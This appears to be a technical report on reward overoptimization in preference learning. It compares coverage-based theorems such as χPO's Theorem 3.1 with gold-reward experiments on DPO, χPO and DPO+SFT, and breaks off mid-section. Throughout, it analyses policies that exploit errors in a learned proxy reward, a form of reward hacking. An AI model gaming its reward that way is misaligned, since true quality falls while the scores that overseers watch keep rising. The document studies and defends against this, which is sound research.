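# Coverage-based guarantees and measured overoptimization in preference learning

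## Two ways to judge overoptimization: a theorem and a gold reward

Preference learning methods train language models on comparisons between responses. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to respond in the preferred way. Many methods use the comparisons to learn a score, called the proxy reward, and then train the model to score highly. Because the proxy is learned from limited data, it contains errors, and a model trained hard against it may score well only because of those errors. Researchers call it overoptimization when true quality stalls or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

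Theorists judge how well a method resists overoptimization by proving an upper limit on how far the trained model can fall short of a good one, provided the training data covers good responses well enough. Experimenters instead pick a trusted "gold" reward to stand in for human judgment and track it during training.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(a | x) to each possible response a to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. The data consists of n prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one the annotator preferred.

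The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links those choices to quality. It gives every response a numerical reward r(x, a) and sets the probability that an annotator prefers a to b at

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so comparisons can never settle the absolute level of the reward for a given prompt.

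The proxy reward r̂ is then fitted by standard maximum likelihood, which chooses the r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means minimizing the average of −log σ(r̂(x, a₊) − r̂(x, a₋)), where a₊ is the preferred response in a pair and a₋ is the other.

The next stage trains the policy to maximize

E_π[r̂(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, as measured by the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is there to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to stop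 it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which folds the two stages into one. The derivation starts from a known fact: for any reward r̂, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has the closed form

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(r̂(x, a) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate for a language model. Solving for the reward gives r̂(x, a) = β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

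−log σ( β log[π(a₊ | x) / π_ref(a₊ | x)] − β log[π(a₋ | x) / π_ref(a₋ | x)] ),

averaged over the pairs. Minimizing it needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely, with most weight on the pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. DPO still has a proxy reward, though. It is implicit in the policy, as β times the log density ratio, and it can be wrong in the same way as an explicit one.

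Developers often run DPO on a public dataset whose responses came from some other model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference policy on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between that policy and the model that generated the data. The theorems, however, assume that π_ref itself generated the data.

### Measuring the failure with a gold reward

Tracking true quality through a training run would take a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a gold reward, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized policies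 against the proxies. Since the gold model could easily score any response, they could plot both gold and proxy scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

They optimized with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Simple formulas fitted the gold score well: d(u − v·d) for best-of-n and d(u − v·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and u and v are fitted constants. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the whole gain has vanished. The team chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000.

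Larger proxy reward models and more data both reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. An explicit KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward.

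Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in the gold score to the policy drifting toward responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better across the range of lengths in that data but not beyond it. Coverage is meant to capture this same failure. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, though more slowly than the proxy score.

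The design measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people actually want. Researchers still use it, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that it appeals because a small model imitating a large gold model mimics a large model imitating human judgment.

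Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a much larger version of the gold-reward experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score for each dataset size grew roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40 percent between 600 comparisons and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

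This design is hard to apply to DPO, which has no separate proxy model to plot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and similar methods, and it measures quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 prefers the policy's response to the one in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

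A win rate still measures something different from a gold reward. The gold model produced the training labels, so when gold and proxy scores diverge, the cause is the learning process. A judge that did not label the data may disagree with whoever did. A win rate also ignores the size of each win. A policy that is slightly better than the baseline on every prompt can win 100 percent of the time, while one that is far better on 60 percent of prompts and slightly worse on the rest wins 60 percent, even if its average quality is higher.

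### How an offline guarantee reads

The theorems concern offline learning, in which all the pairs exist before training starts and nobody collects more. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy, π̂ for the policy that training produces, and π_c for a comparator policy, the one against which the theorem measures π̂. A typical guarantee then has this shape: with probability at least 1 − δ,

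J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × √( coverage × log(|Π| / δ) / n ).

The left side is the shortfall. On the right, n is the number of preference pairs, and halving the bound takes four times as many. |Π| is the number of policies in the class that training searches. The bound depends on its logarithm, so a class of a billion policies contributes only about 21. The constant depends on the range of the rewards, among other things. Steier (2025) surveys such results in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and finds that in nearly all of them the data needed for an error of ε is roughly coverage times complexity, divided by ε². Steier offers this formula as a reading aid, not a theorem.

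Most such results also assume realizability: the model class contains the true reward or, for methods like DPO, the ideal regularized policy. This assumption probably fails for real models. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true human reward generally lies outside the class.

Coverage takes a little more explaining. The coverage coefficient C^π is the average density ratio π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) over responses drawn from π. This is the version that Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the largest ratio instead, written C^π_∞ here. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses:

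| Response | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π | Density ratio | Contribution to C^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.185 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.13 | 13 | 1.690 |

The contributions add up to C^π = 2.875. This is an average of the ratios, so it can never exceed the largest one, C^π_∞ = 13. Response C supplies more than half of C^π, although the policy gives it only 13 percent of the time. Reverse KL is much less sensitive to response C because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, and log 13 is about 2.6. The total reverse KL is 0.42. The chi-squared divergence, (C^π − 1)/2, is 0.94.

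Coverage appears in the bound because it controls how errors carry over from one policy to another. Let e be the error of the learned reward on a response, once the arbitrary constant for each prompt has been fixed. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average of |e| under π ≤ √( C^π × average of e² under π_ref ).

Suppose the reward model is perfect on A and B and off by 1 on C. Its mean squared error under π_ref is then only 0.01. A policy that always gives C has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.01 = 100, so the inequality allows an average error of up to √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which is this policy's actual error.

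An all-policy guarantee uses the worst coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. If the class includes the policy that always gives C, that coefficient is 100, however well the data covers everything else. A single-policy guarantee uses only the comparator's coefficient. If the comparator is the policy that always gives B, the coefficient is 1/0.25 = 4, and the bound is five times smaller with the rest of the formula unchanged. The reference policy's own coefficient is 1, so, as Huang and colleagues point out, a single-policy guarantee also ensures that training never leaves the model much worse than where it started. If C is the best response, however, neither kind of guarantee gives a tight bound on how far the trained model falls short of it.

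### Pessimism in a bandit

Single-policy guarantees usually come from pessimism, which means lowering a response's estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty given the data. A bandit problem, where a learner must choose one of several actions, or "arms", using a record of past payoffs, illustrates this most clearly. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best arm always pays 1/2, and each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

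Suppose there are ten arms and 1,000 records, 991 of them for the best arm and one for each of the other nine. Even with this nearly ideal data, a greedy learner, which picks the arm with the highest average payoff, is likely to choose wrongly. The chance that at least one of the nine single trials paid 1 is about 92 percent. When that happens, the learner picks a bad arm, because that arm's average is 1 and the best arm's is 1/2.

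A pessimistic learner subtracts √(log(2K/δ) / 2N) from each arm's average, where K is the number of arms, N is the number of times that arm appears in the record, and δ is the tolerated chance of error. With δ = 0.001, the deduction is 0.07 for the best arm and 2.2 for an arm with a single trial. The adjusted scores are 0.43 and −1.2, so the learner picks the best arm.

This does not require the learner to observe payoffs directly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a similar result for preference pairs. In a problem with four actions, the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average at any sample size n above one, while the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

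*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) divides the shortfall of an offline method into three parts: intrinsic uncertainty, spurious correlation and optimization error. The lucky arm is an example of spurious correlation, because the same luck inflates its estimate and causes it to be chosen. Pessimism removes this part but not intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the data contains too little information about the best policy and which no algorithm can remove.

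The main difficulty for language models is finding a usable measure of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a practical form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues argue that reverse KL is too weak for this purpose, so they propose χPO, a variant of DPO with a chi-squared penalty.

### Worst cases and single cases

A guarantee must hold for every problem that satisfies its assumptions, including the worst one. An experiment with a gold reward tests a method on only one problem, with one gold model, one set of prompts and one reference policy. The worst problem for a method may be very different from summarization or chat.

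Two upper bounds on loss do not by themselves rank two methods. Suppose method A provably loses at most 0.2 and method B at most 0.6. On a given task, A might lose 0.15 and B 0.05 without contradicting either bound. B's bound may be larger because B fails badly on some unusual problem, or only because nobody has proved a tighter one.

The bandit results of Rashidinejad and colleagues include a real example. One learner ignores payoffs and picks whichever arm appears most often in the data. If the best arm makes up more than half of the records, this learner's expected loss shrinks exponentially as records accumulate, while the guaranteed bound on the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is now the total number of records. If the best arm makes up less than half, picking the most common arm can fail completely, but the pessimistic guarantee still holds. They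 also prove that no single setting of their pessimistic method is optimal in both situations, and someone who has only the data may not know which situation applies.

Theorems can rank two methods on the same problem if they prove a lower bound on one method's loss and a smaller upper bound on the other's. Zhu and colleagues prove such bounds for the greedy and pessimistic policies, showing that greedy learning can fail where pessimism succeeds. How often real preference data resembles the four-action example is an empirical question.

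The theorem and the experiment also measure somewhat different things. The theorem bounds how far the final policy falls short of a comparator, while the experiment shows whether gold reward peaks and then falls during training. A policy that barely moves from π_ref never overoptimizes, but it may fall far short of a good comparator. Another policy's gold reward may drop slightly after its peak and still end up much higher than the first policy's. Comparing the two kinds of evidence therefore requires the level of gold reward as well as the size of its drop.

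The size of the bound matters too. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a proof that the shortfall is at most 5 is vacuous, because the shortfall can never exceed 1. Steier notes that poor coverage can make a guarantee vacuous no matter how simple the rest of the problem is, and coverage coefficients can become very large when a language model trains for a long time.

Gold-reward experiments often break the theorems' assumptions. Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas under Bradley-Terry the label for a close pair is nearly random. Aouad and colleagues ran their experiment with both kinds of labels. Sampling from the Bradley-Terry formula changed about a third of the labels, but the peak still grew slowly, with a slightly looser fit. Realizability is harder to restore, because the proxies in both experiments were much smaller than the gold model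 and probably could not have reproduced it with any amount of data. If a method with a strong guarantee overoptimizes in such a test, the theorem may still be correct, because the test may not meet its assumptions.

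## χPO: a chi-squared guarantee and a summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues measure uncertainty with the density ratio, which DPO already calculates. χPO changes one line of DPO's loss, and they prove that this change is enough for a single-policy guarantee.

The χPO paper begins with two possible causes of offline overoptimization. The preference data may contain too little information about the responses it leaves out, in which case no algorithm can help, or it may contain enough information that existing algorithms fail to use. The ten-armed bandit suggests the second explanation, because a pessimistic learner succeeds there on the same records that mislead a greedy one. χPO is an attempt to extend that result to language models.

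### One extra term in the loss

DPO's loss comes from the reverse KL penalty, but the same derivation works for a whole family of penalties. Write z for the density ratio π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x), and let the penalty be the average under π_ref of some convex function f(z). For one prompt, the ideal policy maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π_ref(a) f(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

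r(a) = β f′(z) + λ.

The constant λ enforces the constraint and is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, just as the Z(x) terms did for DPO. This leaves f′, the "link function" between density ratios and rewards. For reverse KL, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1. The 1 also cancels, leaving DPO's logarithm.

For the chi-squared divergence, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 and f′(z) = z − 1. Here the derivation breaks down. A probability cannot go below zero, so a response with a low enough reward ends up at exactly zero, where the derivative condition no longer holds. Huang and colleagues get around this by adding the two penalties together:

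f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z log z, so f′(z) = (z − 1) + (log z + 1) = z + log z.

Because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero, the ideal policy now gives some probability to everything that π_ref can produce. The pessimism comes from the chi-squared part. The KL part is needed only to make the algebra valid, and shrinking its weight to almost nothing barely changes the guarantee.

With φ(z) = z + log z, the χPO loss for a preference pair is

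−log σ( clip[ β φ(z₊) − β φ(z₋) ] ),

where z₊ and z₋ are the density ratios of the preferred response and the other one. The clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, adapt the method to private and corrupted labels, and they describe the clipping as mainly a way to get a slightly tighter bound.

The new term has little effect when the ratio is small but dominates when it is large. For a response to become 100 times as likely as it was under π_ref, the implicit reward must rise by β log 100, or 4.6β, under DPO and by 103.6β under χPO.

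This caps the ideal policy's probability ratios. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so some response must have a ratio of at most 1. Since rewards differ by at most R and φ(1) = 1, the largest ratio z satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β, which implies z ≤ 1 + R/β. Under reverse KL, the same argument gives only z ≤ exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the first cap is 21 and the second is about 485 million. These caps limit only increases in probability, and both penalties let the policy cut a response's probability by a factor of roughly exp(R/β).

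### What Theorem 3.1 promises

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards between 0 and R, and that π_ref generated both responses in every pair. It also assumes realizability, which here means that the policy class Π contains the ideal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty at the chosen β. Finally, no policy in the class may have implicit rewards for the same prompt that differ by more than some V, which is at least R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that minimizes the χPO loss satisfies, up to a constant factor and for every comparator π_c at once,

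J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + β C + (1/β) · V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient.

The first term is the usual statistical error, in the form that single-policy guarantees generally take. The second is the bias from a heavy penalty, which stops the policy from following even a correct reward estimate toward the comparator. The third is the error from overoptimization, which grows as the penalty weakens. None of the terms includes the coverage of the learned policy. The factors of e^(2R) and V can make the whole expression very large.

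A larger β raises the second term and lowers the third. The best compromise makes both about the same size as the first term, but finding it requires knowing C. Someone who does not know C can set β in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound then grows with C rather than √C. For a comparator with C = 9, this makes the bound larger by a factor of three. Huang and colleagues show that, if the policy class comes from a class of bounded reward models, a single β gives the better rate for all comparators. They add in a footnote that they see no clear way to find this β from data, because it depends on the coverage and true reward of policies that nobody has measured.

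When π_ref did not generate the data, developers may be unable to correct for the difference. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that some responses, such as those from GPT-4 in the UltraFeedback dataset, come from proprietary models whose probabilities outsiders cannot see.

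The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. People's preferences can be cyclic, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a, and no reward function can represent that. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee for such general preferences. They construct two problems, each with a well-covered solution (largest density ratio at most 2), and show that every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however many pairs it is given.

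The limit V on differences in implicit reward keeps the density ratios of every policy in the class below about V/β. The class therefore already has a form of all-policy coverage, which might seem to assume the conclusion. Huang and colleagues reply that the chi-squared penalty produces this limit by itself. The ideal policy's ratios are at most 1 + R/β, so policies that go far beyond that cap can be excluded without losing the ideal policy. DPO allows no such filtering, because the ideal KL-regularized policy can have ratios near exp(R/β), and any class that contains it must allow them. They argue that DPO's bias is unacceptable unless β shrinks like a power of 1/n, which makes exp(R/β) so large that DPO's guarantee is vacuous. Theorem 3.1 is also tighter than the result of plugging V/β into an all-policy bound for χPO.

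### How the penalty absorbs the error

The proof treats χPO as reward learning. The policy π̂ has an implicit reward r̂ = β φ(z), and minimizing the χPO loss is the same as fitting that reward to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood. Let e(a, b) be the error in the estimated reward difference between responses a and b, and let ε² be the average of e² when both responses come from π_ref. Standard results on maximum likelihood show that ε² shrinks in proportion to log(|Π|/δ) / n.

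The factor of e^(4R) in this step comes from the Bradley-Terry model, not from χPO. Under that model, a response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3 percent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8 percent, so it takes a great deal of data to distinguish the two gaps. Other guarantees for preference learning contain a similar exponential.

So the reward is accurate on the data. To carry that accuracy over to another policy π, the proof uses the same inequality as before, now for pairs of responses. Draw a from π and b from π_ref. An average under π equals an average under π_ref with each response weighted by its density ratio, so

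average of |e(a, b)| = average under π_ref of z(a) · |e(a, b)|
≤ √(average of z² under π_ref) × √(average of e² under π_ref)
= √(C^π) × ε.

The second line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the third holds because the average of z² under π_ref equals the average of z under π. A chi-squared penalty therefore acts on the quantity that limits how far a reward error can grow.

Applying this bound to both the comparator and the learned policy gives a shortfall of at most √C · ε + √Ĉ · ε, where Ĉ is the coverage coefficient of π̂. So far, the only limit on Ĉ is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class, so this is only an all-policy guarantee. According to Huang and colleagues, it is also the best available for methods without pessimism, such as DPO.

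To improve on it, they show that π̂ maximizes the penalized objective under its own implicit reward. The derivation of the link function runs backward as well as forward: given any policy with positive probabilities, the reward β φ(z) is one for which that policy is ideal. Write Ĵ(π) for the average of r̂ under π minus both penalties, and measure every average relative to π_ref so that the arbitrary level of the reward drops out. The shortfall then splits into three parts:

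[J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is zero or negative, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The first part shows how much the objective undervalues the comparator. It is at most √C · ε plus the comparator's penalties, which are of order βC. The last part shows how much the objective overvalues the learned policy, and it is at most

√Ĉ · ε − β(Ĉ − 1)/2.

The penalty now enters with a minus sign, and it grows faster than the error term does. Even at its worst value of Ĉ, this expression cannot exceed ε²/(2β) + β/2. Suppose ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05. If Ĉ = 4, the error term is 0.2 and the penalty 0.075, for a net overvaluation of 0.125, which is the maximum. If Ĉ = 100, the error term rises to 1 but the penalty rises to about 2.5. The learned policy's coverage has dropped out of the bound, and adding up what remains gives the three terms of the theorem. (V enters because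 clipping hides large reward differences from the loss, so the proof has to allow for them separately.)

Reverse KL cannot guarantee a penalty large enough to offset the error term. Suppose a policy shifts 10 percent of its probability to a response that π_ref gives one time in a million. Then Ĉ is about 10,000 and, with the same ε and β, the error term is 10. The chi-squared penalty is about 250, more than enough to offset that error, while the KL penalty is only about 0.05.

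### Four actions and a wrong reward estimate

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one prompt, four actions and n preference pairs. The reference policy picks a baseline action half the time, each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n), and a filler action the rest of the time. The baseline action has a reward of 0.5 and the filler action has a reward of 0. One rare action has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which.

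With n = 10, the data contains 20 responses, and there is a 12 percent chance that they include neither rare action. In that case, the data fits both possibilities equally well. Huang and colleagues suppose that the learner picks the wrong one and believes that the worthless rare action, the "decoy", is the best. Both methods start from this mistaken reward. The paper plots the resulting policies but does not tabulate the rewards, so the numbers below were calculated for this report from its formulas, with β = 0.2 for both methods.

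| Action | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.436 | 0.696 |
| Best | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Decoy | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.531 | 0.155 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.029 | 0.132 |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.22** | **0.36** |

DPO overoptimizes here. Its estimated reward rises from 0.30 to 0.75 while its true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.22. χPO raises the estimate to only 0.50 and improves the true reward. Neither method can find the best action, whose coverage coefficient is 20, but χPO moves toward the baseline, whose coefficient is 2, as a single-policy guarantee is meant to ensure.

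DPO also shifts probability from both actions in the data to the decoy, which nobody rated. Huang and colleagues connect this with what several teams have seen in real DPO runs, where preferred and rejected responses both become less likely during training.

The table overstates χPO's advantage because β is not comparable across the two penalties. At β = 0.2, the reverse KL from the reference policy is 1.11 for DPO and only 0.24 for χPO. DPO needs a β of about 0.44 to match χPO's KL, and its true reward is then 0.33. With β tuned separately for each method, DPO reaches a true reward of 0.335 (at β = 0.56) and χPO reaches 0.373 (at β = 0.14). The gap in true reward is 0.14 at equal β, but only 0.03 at equal KL and 0.04 with separate tuning. Roughly three-quarters of the gap at equal β came from DPO drifting further from the reference policy.

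With more data, the comparison at equal β can even reverse. These figures still assume that the data contains neither rare action and that the tie breaks the wrong way:

| n | DPO, β = 0.2 | χPO, β = 0.2 | DPO, best β | χPO, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.365 | 0.335 (β = 0.56) | 0.373 (β = 0.14) |
| 100 | 0.416 | 0.393 | 0.418 (β = 0.22) | 0.478 (β = 0.07) |
| 1,000 | 0.457 | 0.395 | 0.470 (β = 0.14) | 0.497 (β = 0.05) |

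In this example, DPO overoptimizes badly when β is below 1/(2 log n). That threshold falls from 0.22 at n = 10 to 0.11 at n = 100, because the decoy starts out rarer and takes over only when the penalty is weaker. So β = 0.2 is too small for DPO with 10 pairs but nearly ideal with 100. With 100 pairs, the same β makes χPO far too cautious, and DPO performs better.

With separate tuning, χPO beats DPO at every n. Its lead in true reward rises from 0.04 to 0.06 and then falls to 0.03 as both methods approach the baseline's 0.5, but the ratio of their shortfalls from the baseline keeps growing. DPO's shortfall is 1.3 times χPO's at n = 10, about 4 times at n = 100 and about 11 times at n = 1,000.

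Huang and colleagues state a much stronger result, that DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. The single-prompt example does not show this, since tuned DPO's shortfall there also shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The proof needs a second prompt, on which the baseline action leads the others by only log 2 / (2 log n), or 0.05 at n = 1,000. Any β large enough to protect DPO from the decoy on one prompt keeps it too close to its reference policy on the other, where it picks the baseline at most two-thirds of the time. Averaged over both prompts, the resulting shortfall is at least 0.006 at n = 1,000. This bound is smaller than 1/√n, which is 0.03, so the difference in rates is little evidence of which method is better at that sample size. The result also holds for DPO with an added supervised loss, because both candidate rewards score equally well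 on that loss too.

χPO's guarantee protects against the tie breaking the wrong way, but χPO also gains less when it breaks the right way. In that case, at n = 10 and β = 0.2, DPO earns 0.75 and χPO only 0.50, because DPO puts more probability on the action that turns out to be best. If a fair coin breaks the tie, DPO averages 0.49 and χPO 0.43.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary evaluation of χPO against DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between pairs of summaries. The reference policy was Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on example summaries, and the preference data contained 92,900 training pairs. GPT-4o judged each trained model's summaries of 512 posts against those in the fine-tuning dataset, with each pair shown in random order. The table gives win rates in percent at the end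 of training, with the standard error over three random seeds.

| Epochs | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.005 | χPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

In the standard DPO setup, with β = 0.05 and one epoch (one pass through the training data), the win rates of χPO and DPO differ by 0.7 points, well within the standard error of about 2.5. χPO is clearly ahead in every other setting. When a developer trains too long or sets β too low, χPO's worst win rate is 48.0 percent, while DPO's is 0.5 percent, or two or three wins out of 512.

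The evidence does not show that χPO is better when both methods are well tuned. Its best win rate is 56.5 percent, and DPO's is 55.8 percent. The standard errors reflect only variation across random seeds. The choice of the 512 posts adds roughly two more points of uncertainty to each figure, though both methods share the same posts.

DPO may also do better than the table shows. When Huang and colleagues tracked the win rate over two epochs, DPO peaked after about half an epoch, with high variance between seeds, and then declined. χPO improved smoothly and leveled off in the second epoch. A developer who checked quality during training could have stopped DPO near its peak.

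The choice of β values also favors χPO. In the four-action example, DPO needs a larger β than χPO at every n, but the experiment uses only the standard DPO setting and one ten times smaller. A larger β might have slowed DPO's decline over four epochs.

As in the example, drift differed at the same β, and χPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was much lower than DPO's. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that χPO regularizes more strongly and strikes a better balance. However, part of DPO's decline could be due to its moving further from the reference policy, and they did not compare the two methods at matched KL.

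The version of χPO in these runs also differed slightly from the one in Theorem 3.1. Large density ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the link z^α + γ log z, with some numerical clipping. For each setting, they searched over α = 1/4 or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1. DPO doesn't have these parameters, so it got no equivalent search. Their appendix reports the chosen α as 1.25 or 2.00, which makes sense only if these values are 1 + α. On that reading, the full chi-squared term (α = 1) was used in only one of the six settings, β = 0.05 with two epochs. The others used the fourth root of the density ratio, which grows much more slowly. Huang and colleagues say that such penalties also have single-policy guarantees, though with a slower rate in n.

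Four of the six settings used the link z^(1/4) + 0.1 log z, which is a weaker restraint than DPO's logarithm at moderate ratios. The two cross at a ratio of about 6,000. That is modest for a whole response because the ratio multiplies over its tokens, so a 30-token summary reaches it if each token becomes a third more likely.

Beyond that point, the modified link is much stricter. Suppose β = 0.005 and the policy must represent a reward lead of 1 purely by making one response more likely. Under DPO, that response's density ratio must reach e^200, or about 10^87. Under the modified link it must reach about 1.6 billion, and under the full chi-squared link only about 200. This probably explains why even the weakened χPO held up at β = 0.005 while DPO collapsed. It suggests that the penalty's severity at extreme ratios matters more than its exact chi-squared form.

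The experiment has no gold reward, though a later independent test supplies one. People labeled the training pairs, and disagreement between them and GPT-4o might affect small differences, such as the 5.8-point gap after two epochs, but it could hardly produce a win rate of 0.5 percent. The results also omit the reference policy's win rate, so they do not show which runs finished worse than they started.

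Huang and colleagues emphasize robustness over the best score. They argue that a small β and a long training run leave more room for improvement but also expose a method to overoptimization. In theory, χPO can use a small β safely where DPO cannot. The best β depends on quantities that a developer does not know, so a method that tolerates a poor choice is valuable even if the two methods would perform equally well with a perfect one. DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 is also the kind of failure one would expect from its cap of exp(R/β).

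The experiment supports χPO as far as its lowest win rates go, but lowering β did not bring the expected improvement. χPO's best win rate was 52.8 percent at β = 0.005, compared with 56.5 percent at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, its win rate was also 8 points lower after four epochs than after two, though the four-epoch run used a weaker link function. Theorem 3.1 has no term for training time, so it predicts neither this drop nor DPO's larger one.

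## An independent gold-reward test of DPO, χPO and an added supervised loss

χPO is not the only variant of DPO with a single-policy guarantee. Another adds a supervised loss, which trains the model to reproduce responses from the data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, compared both variants with plain DPO, using a gold reward to label the training pairs and to score the results. They developed neither variant, although they were also testing a method of their own.

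### The guarantee for an added supervised loss

Teams led by Zhihan Liu, Shicong Cen and Adam Fisch proposed versions of the supervised loss in 2024. The combined method usually goes by the name DPO+SFT, for supervised fine-tuning. As Huang and colleagues explain, it derives from a problem in which the policy has to do well under the least favorable reward that still fits the data:

max over π, min over r of α [ average of r under π − average of r under π_ref − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + loss(r).

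Here r ranges over a class of candidate rewards, loss(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the recorded preferences, and α sets the weight of the adversarial part.

The minimum over r makes the objective pessimistic. Suppose a response appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck. A candidate reward can give that response a low score and fit the data only slightly worse, because it gets just one comparison wrong. The low score also lowers the score of any policy that relies on the response. Giving a low score to a response that won hundreds of comparisons would raise the loss far more. The worst-case reward therefore lowers the scores of responses that have little data supporting them, without requiring an uncertainty estimate for each one. Liu's team proved a single-policy guarantee for the policy that solves this problem.

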